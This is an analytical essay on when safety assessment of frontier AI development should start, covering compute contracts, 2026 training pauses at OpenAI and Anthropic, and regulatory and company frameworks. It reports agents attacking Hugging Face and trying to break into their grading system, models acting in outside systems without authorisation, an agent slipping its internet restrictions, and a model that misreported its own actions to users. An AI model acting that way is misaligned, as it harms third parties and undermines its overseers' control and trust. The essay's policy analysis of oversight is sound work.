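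Unmet demand may not last either. The broker cited by Business Today calculates that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. The broker expects a further temporary decline in early 2027, as new capacity arrives before the customers do. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's sales would total about $68 billion a year.

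The contracts commit Anthropic to finding some very large and profitable use for AI hardware for many years, but not to any particular model, so a single run is fairly cheap to stop. Anthropic could move money from one model to another, or from research to serving customers, far more easily than it could decide to do much less AI work.

### Promises to investors

Expectations are less binding than contracts, but they also make a programme harder to redirect. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, while much of the company's own spending is fixed. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments. It has been trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum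 payments, which would make its income more secure but also give it more obligations to meet.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. This is one commentator's reading, but if it is right, the later stages of the programme are part of what investors have paid for.

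Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before it sold shares in November, and the sale raised another $81 billion. Together these would cover about three years of obligations at the first year's rate, but less than half of what falls due by the end of 2030. The company could therefore afford a fairly long interruption, but not to give up growing unless its suppliers agreed to new terms.

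### Weights that nobody can call back

A company can pay to get out of a lease, but it cannot buy back every copy of a model that has been stolen. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. While the only copies are on the developer's own machines, the developer can restrict or delete the model. If someone steals the weights, the thief can still use the stolen copy after the developer deletes the original.

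Releasing the weights openly has the same effect, but is deliberate. DeepSeek has published the weights of R1, so even if it stopped all work on the model, other people would still have it and could train it further, including to remove its safeguards. A developer that finds a mistake in a model it hosts can change or withdraw the model, but with open weights it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Openness has benefits, since outsiders can study the model and do not depend on one company. But the developer's last chance to reconsider comes before release, however little the model cost to train.

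It is harder to say when the risk of theft begins, because it exists as soon as there is something worth stealing. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next base model partly to strengthen its protection against theft of weights and intellectual property. Security improvements made after the run had produced valuable weights would not have protected any copy already stolen.

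A reviewer can compare the cost of leaving a contract with the harm that leaving would prevent. But once the weights have spread, nobody can reverse it. The cost K is then effectively infinite, so only an assessment before the weights spread can help.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused RL training on models intended for deployment for two weeks while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned RL run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* says the stricter standards had caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", but OpenAI gave no total. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives a dollar figure only for investigating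 the incident, not for the pause. Outside experts estimated that the investigation had used $4 million to $15 million of computing power.

OpenAI estimates that its wider monitoring, which continues after the pause, adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. This lasting change in how the company works is arguably more important than the two lost weeks.

Forlini reports that smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued during the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but that "neither is stopping". Andrew Freedman, who leads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment internally.

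The second pause began in September, after an agent found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. This time OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Infocom, a Greek technology site that relays TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI later wrote that the suspension had set it back competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. TechCrunch was still asking OpenAI at the end of November whether the pause was over, so outsiders cannot say how long it lasted or how far it set OpenAI back.

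OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after announcing the September pause, so it evidently had enough other work to keep releasing new models.

### A cancelled release and a saved base model

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had performed worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Mowshowitz. The model was more often dishonest with users about what it had done, pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI told the newspaper that this case was separate from the models whose training it had paused.

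The company lost a release and presumably some of the RL training behind it. It kept the base model, which it hoped to use for further RL runs and later GPT-6 models. Because pre-training is usually the largest phase, keeping the base model probably saved most of the investment. On CNBC, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, which seems fair for a product that users would have liked less than its predecessor.

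This is good evidence for late testing. OpenAI found the problem in a finished model and acted on it, which it could do because K was low. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if the fault lay in the base model, or if customers preferred the unsafe version.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after its models entered outside systems without permission, and had resumed most of that work by the beginning of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that pre-training of the next frontier model would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January,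 according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This delay came earlier in a model's development than any of OpenAI's announced pauses.

The delay required staff as well as time. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, having already moved dozens, mainly from its RL, pre-training and inference teams. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

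If Anthropic's obligations for the year are spread evenly, about $8 billion will come due in any six weeks. The delay itself costs less than that, because the hardware can be used for other work. The greater harm is probably to Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

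Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although its prospectus had warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. But the rise is poor evidence that safety pays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them.

Tech Trenches is sceptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the run begin, and the company decides when it is satisfied. The writer still believes the schedule changed, because the prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October and a false statement there would carry legal risk. He also notes that Anthropic's new models kept reaching customers on schedule throughout the autumn. This is expected, since postponing pre-training affects products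 many months later, but it also means that Anthropic had not yet felt much of the cost.

### Stopping a run or changing the plan

In each of these cases the company stopped or postponed something, improved its safeguards and intended to continue towards the same long-term aim. The 2026 record is therefore strong evidence that developers can stop a training run, but almost no evidence about whether they could abandon a line of development, because neither company tried. The cases are also a selected sample, since companies are most likely to pause when a pause would do them little harm.

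Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing AI development. He calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", citing its benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

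They disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is and what China would do, but the disagreement also affects K. A company that pauses alone may lose its place to a competitor. If its competitors pause too, it loses less of its lead but still has to pay for its machines. Coordination would therefore reduce the competitive loss from changing a programme but not the financial cost, which might even grow as the resale market for computing power weakened.

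One of Anthropic's other measures does alter the programme slightly. Tech Trenches reports that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The pause is short, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, but unlike a delay to a single training run, the rule interrupts the use of one model to develop the next.

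The financial commitments begin much earlier than any of these interruptions. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent results to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. A review at the start of pre-training can still stop the run, but by then the company has usually contracted for the computing capacity. OpenAI plans to have an automated researcher in March 2028. If it buys on a similar schedule, it will order capacity for that system between September 2026 and March 2027 or, more probably, earlier, since it has to train the system first.

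## Which starting points have been proposed for AI?

Researchers have proposed starting safety assessment at almost every stage between planning and release. Most proposals would begin when pre-training starts or later, well after a developer has usually ordered its computing capacity. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also proposed assessments that would fall due when models reach an agreed level of ability.

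Many experts want more than one assessment. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed people from AI companies, universities and civil society about what developers of the most advanced AI should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98 percent agreed that developers should assess risks before deploying a model, and 94 percent agreed that they should do so before training it. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 practices in the survey, so the 94 percent figure is less notable than it may seem. It is also easier to agree that an assessment should take place than on how much it should cover or whether it could stop a training run.

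### Inspecting a finished model

The latest of these starting points is just before release. In June 2026 Amodei called for qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he compared this to the technical inspections aircraft must pass.

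Anthropic later shared a draft Bill with members of Congress, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it could foresee harm in the near future that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

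It makes sense to assess a model at this point because testers can examine the model itself and release will expose it to far more people and situations. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that regulators or industry standards could set a minimum period for testing, including the time outside researchers get with the model.

For open weights, release is also the last point at which the developer can control the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort models into three risk zones in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A developer would openly release models in the safest zone, restrict or stage the release of those in the middle zone, and suspend the release of those in the riskiest. They cite GLM-5.3, whose weights became public only after vetted security partners had examined the model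 in controlled settings.

### Harm before release

Campos and colleagues also use the example of an aircraft, but to make the opposite point. An aircraft becomes dangerous when it starts to fly, whereas an AI model could cause harm while its developer is still training it. Inspecting the model just before release would then be like inspecting an aircraft that had already been flying for months.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that governments cannot wait until a model is finished to find out what it can do if someone might steal it first. In its view, no company had by September 2024 reached the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their security since then, but the models have also become more valuable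 to thieves.

Internal use is another reason to start assessment before release, since a developer's staff may rely on a model for months before any customer sees it. Even testing can do harm. In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them.

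Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. He fears that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

A review that began with pre-release testing would have started too late to prevent this harm, because the test itself caused it. Someone needed to check beforehand what the agents could reach if their restrictions failed. That would have required a fairly modest security review of one test, not a forecast of OpenAI's whole programme. The incident is therefore strong evidence against waiting until release to begin assessment, but weaker evidence for starting years ahead.

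### Before a company uses its own model

By November Amodei had moved his proposed starting point earlier. In his second essay, which Lifland quotes at length, he proposed requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally. Under his proposal, the government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

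Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei wants to draw the line somewhere between routine help from AI, such as writing code to filter data, and models that build their successors without people understanding how. The waiting period would give people time to study a model before it helped to develop the next one.

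The choice of starting point could make a real difference at the current pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 76 days after it began to release GPT-6 Astra. A 76-day wait from the start of that release would have kept GPT-6 Astra out of such work until its successor came out. The wait would have ended sooner if it had begun when OpenAI finished training the model.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect with their own model of AI research. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, they expect it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. They estimate that postponing one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three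 days, although they think this is slightly too low. These are all medians of very wide ranges, but they suggest that a review before a model joins the research effort could affect the programme more than a review before a single run.

According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Altman wants developers to have agreed, by the time models are first used, on how to evaluate them and how to challenge their safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It is unclear from the report whether Altman counts use by the developer's own staff as first use.

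### While the model is in training

Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing for extreme risks at regular intervals during a training run. If the results are worrying, the developer can pause the run and find out why, then change the data, the design or the training tasks. It can also settle for a smaller model. They warn against adjustments that merely improve the model's test scores.

They also advise developers not to assume that a run will finish on schedule, and to have other useful work ready for the machines. Stopping a run would then be less disruptive, so developers would be more likely to act on the test results.

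Campos and colleagues would decide before training begins what level of protection each level of danger requires. The developer would have to stop if a model reached a danger level before the matching protection was in place. In their invented example, a model that solves 60 percent of the tasks in a hacking test needs RAND's third level of security to keep the risk of serious economic damage below 1 percent a year. They admit that such numbers are hard to establish with current methods. The rule still has the advantage that managers write it before they have a promising model they want to keep training.

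### Before the run begins

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations proposed a training risk assessment before a model is trained. Developers would make forecasts from weaker models and look for unwanted behaviour that had worsened as earlier models grew larger. Sufficiently worrying results should delay the training run, and in a "mature" system an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky run.

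*Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes how governments could reach that point gradually. At first, companies would only have to tell the government about large training runs in advance. Later, they would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case with evidence about expected abilities, security and testing plans. Eventually, such runs might need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments already do. Governments could enforce these rules by limiting access to advanced chips.

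The trigger would be the amount of computing power planned for the run. A model's abilities would be a more direct measure, but nobody knows them before training, whereas a developer knows roughly how much computing power it intends to use. The author expected the trigger to affect only a few companies once or twice a year, and to add little work because they plan and check such runs anyway.

This scheme depends on computing power remaining a good guide to danger, and the author concedes that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms let developers get more capability from less computing power. It also fits pre-training better than later stages of training. A rule aimed at new pre-training runs could have missed much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came mostly from those later stages.

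### At the planning stage

Campos and colleagues would start still earlier and do most risk management before the final training run begins. Some protections, such as secure storage for a model's weights, take a long time to build. There is also less commercial pressure to cut corners when a launch is further away.

They say that, without the new model, a developer can describe step by step how known risks might lead to harm, decide how much risk is acceptable, set the danger levels, and prepare protections for those it expects the model to cross. Only measuring the model's abilities and searching for dangers that nobody predicted have to wait for the model itself. They think regulators should, in principle, decide how much risk is acceptable, as aviation regulators do.

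Tse and colleagues give a further reason for starting assessment early with open-weight models. Other people can remove safeguards that a developer added after pre-training, but they cannot reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data therefore lasts longer than most later protections, although a user can still supply the missing information. The developer should also estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Evidence suggests that this difference increases with model size, so it should influence the choice of size.

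An assessment at this stage can change the model's design. But both groups describe the plan for a particular model, so a developer could follow their advice carefully for every model without asking whether the series as a whole was heading in the wrong direction.

### Limits that companies would share

Pachocki's November proposal is based on limits rather than a stage of development. He wants developers to agree not to cross these limits, measured by perplexity and other indicators, until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out while it works.

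Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed shared industry limits tied to perplexity. Such a limit could take effect before a training run starts, because developers could use their forecasts of pre-training error to avoid runs that would cross it. But Pachocki did not set the first limit, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

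On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further, proposing in a short statement that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They said the test at the first threshold should be whether people can monitor the models, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. They want the rules to apply to everyone so that the more cautious companies do not fall behind.

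They also proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits concern where the whole series of models should end, which testing the next model cannot settle. They say society must decide this, but do not explain how it should do so.

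Amodei's fifth principle for legislation is similar. According to Diario TI, he would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he doesn't suggest values for them. He prefers this to limiting how much computing power companies may use.

Lifland disagrees and would rather limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed domestic regulation in August. It defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level is developed in a country or internationally, so pacing applies to the whole series from the start. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, but limiting it would also slow some harmless work.

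Other critics want to rule out the later stages regardless of what any review finds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would decide the matter before evidence from later models was available, which suits people who think gathering that evidence is itself too dangerous.

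### The case for starting later

Amodei gives a good argument against starting too early. He thinks slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment risks, he writes, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the danger.

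The same reasoning applies to assessments. Reviewers in 2023 could have described a future with autonomous agents, but they had little evidence about how such agents would behave or which safeguards would work. However, the argument could justify waiting indefinitely, since researchers will always learn more from the next model. Amodei avoids this problem by arguing that current models are already informative enough.

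Some evidence appears only after release. Shevlane and colleagues point out that users find new applications for a model and new ways of instructing it, and that it may end up working among many other AI systems. Campos and colleagues note that after release a developer can look for real incidents in its usage records, which are closer to actual harm than test scores are. Both groups treat this as a reason to keep assessing after release, not to skip the earlier work.

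Early assessments can also cause delay on speculative grounds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* would exempt training runs below a certain size to avoid slowing low-risk runs unnecessarily. Anthropic's draft Bill addresses the problem by requiring a foreseeable, near-term risk. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Such a high bar protects developers from guesswork, but a court could act only when the danger was close.

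These objections apply more strongly to an early power to block a programme than to an early review. Stopping a valuable project because of a mistaken forecast would do much more harm than asking a developer to set out its expected risks and alternatives, even if some of the answers turn out to be wrong. In the breeder case, Wright required a document but let the programme continue.

### Triggers, reach and the power to refuse

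The proposals differ in what sets off a review, whether it looks past the next model, and who could refuse permission.

| Proposal | Trigger | Looks beyond the next model? | Who could say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft Bill, as Baker Botts describes it | Severe near-term risk from a model's release or use | No | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Shevlane and colleagues | A planned run, then deployment | No | The developer; later perhaps an auditor or regulator |
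| Campos and colleagues | Planning a model, then reaching set danger levels | Very little | The developer's managers, overseen by its board |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | A planned run above a set amount of computing power | No | Eventually a regulator |
| Tse and colleagues | Each stage of a model, plus periodic reviews of trends | Partly, through the build-up of risk over successive releases | The developer |
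| Amodei, November | Training, internal use, or crossing a threshold | Partly, through the waiting period and thresholds | A government agency |
| Pachocki, and OpenAI on 30 November | Reaching a shared limit | Partly, through a series of limits | Not specified |

How early an assessment starts is separate from how far ahead it looks. Campos and colleagues would start during planning but consider mainly one model. The shared limits cover a long series of models, but a developer might not have to justify itself until it approached the first limit. None of the proposals in the table would have a developer assess its planned series as a whole and compare it with other ways of reaching the same goal, as the breeder ruling required.

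Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive model releases even when each release looks acceptable alone, so they recommend that developers periodically check whether the threshold for release needs to change. Powell raised the same concern about cumulative effects in the coal case. But the recommended check mainly covers what earlier releases have added, so it would not by itself show what the next three would lead to.

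The least settled question is who could block a model. Lifland thinks disputes over blocking are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He would still give the government that power, because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure, to avoid arbitrary decisions made in secret. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that federal law should mostly be a minimum, leaving states free to go further. That would increase the number of bodies able to object, whereas Anthropic's earlier draft would have overridden some state laws.

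Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, which would largely remove the need to choose a starting point. They would have roughly the access of an employee, much as banking supervisors work inside some banks, and would examine training methods as well as finished models. They could watch plans develop without waiting for a training run or a release. But he describes them as verifying, reporting and helping with assessments, so someone else would still have to decide whether to act on their findings.

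## When does assessment begin in practice?

At the end of 2026, most of the rules that developers follow require an assessment only once a model exists in some form. They require it when a developer trains a base model further, lets its own staff rely on a model, or releases it. Companies and governments have tried earlier starting points and dropped several of them. OpenAI, by contrast, has recently moved from checks before release towards checks before part of the training.

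### Growth in computing power as a trigger

In September 2023, companies began to publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out when they will test for severe risks and how they will respond. The early ones tied testing to growth in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with improvements in method. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises ninefold. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every twofold increase, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

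Suppose effective compute grows ninefold in a year. The time it takes to grow by a factor k is then:

months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(9)

Tests would take place roughly every four months under the twofold trigger, every seven and a half under the fourfold trigger, and every ten under the sixfold trigger. If growth sped up to 81-fold a year, each interval would halve. Unlike a fixed calendar, a compute trigger therefore makes tests more frequent when development accelerates. A developer can also estimate from its training plans when the next tests will be due.

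The weakness of these triggers is that models can improve a great deal without much more training. Anthropic allowed for this by also requiring tests after several months of accumulated smaller improvements. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had therefore built automated tests that it could run more frequently.

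### Anthropic's mixture of dates and events

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. This version has no fourfold trigger. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automated research.

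The 30 days run from Anthropic's finding about the model, not from the day staff began using it, so a model could help with research for some time before the public saw any analysis of it. In its next risk report, Anthropic must review whether its decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable, but this review comes after the models have done the work.

At the ninefold annual rate above, effective compute would triple in six months, which is below the old fourfold trigger. At the faster rate, it would increase ninefold in six months. The rules on separate analyses should cover a jump of that size, but they depend more than the old rule did on Anthropic's judgement, because Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" more capable or more dangerous.

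One of Anthropic's thresholds, for automated AI research, measures the series of models as well as the individual model. A model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic bases the normal rate on the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any risk report from which it has removed important information.

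The second condition may be close to being met. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is similar to the condition, although METR measured well-specified tasks and Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities overall. But an assessment triggered only by clear evidence of acceleration may come too late to influence the plans that caused it.

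### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that policy set capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level.

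On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy without that pledge. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

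Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies if the company has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. Its decision in November to postpone pre-training shows that it will still delay work without a binding pledge.

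Anthropic's argument is about what a company should do after an assessment finds a serious danger. It is not a reason to assess later, since a company that would not stop alone can still benefit from knowing early what its next stage involves. But under the old pledge, Anthropic did have an indirect incentive to start work early. To avoid a pause, it had to estimate when its models would reach the next level and prepare the protections by then, a deadline that is easier to miss under the new policy.

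### OpenAI's checks before release

OpenAI's 2025 framework makes the timing of safeguards depend on test results. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

This rule is difficult to apply because a developer may have to train a model before it can tell that the training needed extra protection. Astra, for example, already existed when OpenAI determined on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI extended its new monitoring requirement to every use of Astra involving tools only after that determination.

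In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. In it, OpenAI commits to a set of tests before deployment, but says only that risk assessment "may take place" at any time in a model's life, including during development. The framework covers models in external use, and internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that they might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says the 2025 framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

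OpenAI went further than this wording that August. While its largest planned RL run was on hold, it did smaller training runs and tests to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards. This closely resembles the training risk assessment that Shevlane and colleagues proposed three years earlier, although OpenAI did it after an incident. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company had also begun to rewrite its main framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it.

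### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a new starting point for assessment, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

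*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The team responsible for a run prepares the safety case. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a written dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior staff, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result before the run starts or continues, and any one of them can veto the run.

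The assessment can also reopen during the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If staff discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security weakness, they must start a plan to pause every run it affects. OpenAI had already adopted a similar rule in August, when it told staff to pause suspicious activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

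This improves on a single test before release, because the reviewers decide while they can still change the training. The written dissent and the individual vetoes also make doubts about a run more likely to affect the decision. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

The procedure is also limited to RL training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, which notes that it leaves out internal and external deployment. It leaves out pre-training too. A practical reason to start at the RL phase is that reviewers can study the base model, and the company can use that model for something else if they refuse the run. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept the base model in this way.

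However, Pachocki argued two months later that most of a system's abilities come from pre-training. As chief scientist, he would be one of the reviewers with a veto. If he is right, OpenAI will have taken the most important step in building a model before anyone has to write a safety case. The technical parts of the safety case cover keeping the model safe through alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not which later model it will help to build.

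### Reviews between stages, and outsiders in the building

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers some of what the September guidelines left out. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the main task is to contain the model. Internal deployment calls for alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment adds protection against misuse by large numbers of people.

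For a staged programme, the review before internal deployment is probably the most important of these. It comes just before the company's researchers start to use the model in their own work, including work on its successor. A reviewer could ask how much sooner the successor will arrive because of that use. But there is no equivalent review before research begins, so the company can choose its next model and order the computing capacity without one.

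Some outsiders now take part in assessment before release. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that assess AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, while the AI company Goodfire will analyse models during training. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study, among other questions, whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers.

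Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Each organisation gets the material it needs for a particular study. This access may be enough to judge a training run but seems less suited to finding out what the company plans to build afterwards.

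### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has also given up its compute trigger. As of December 2025, its framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. The company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds set low enough to be triggered before a model reaches a critical level. Setting those thresholds means estimating how much models will improve before the next round of tests, so even this approach requires a short-term forecast.

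Once a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. In September 2025 it extended this practice to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. This was sensible, because the danger from such models may come mainly from what they do inside the company.

Meta's framework, in the version quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), also depends on results. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of several catastrophic scenarios. If the model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the company will stop development. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that only matched what people could already get elsewhere might not reach the threshold. A series of models from competing companies could then become steadily more dangerous without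 any one of them triggering the rule.

### What twelve frameworks promised

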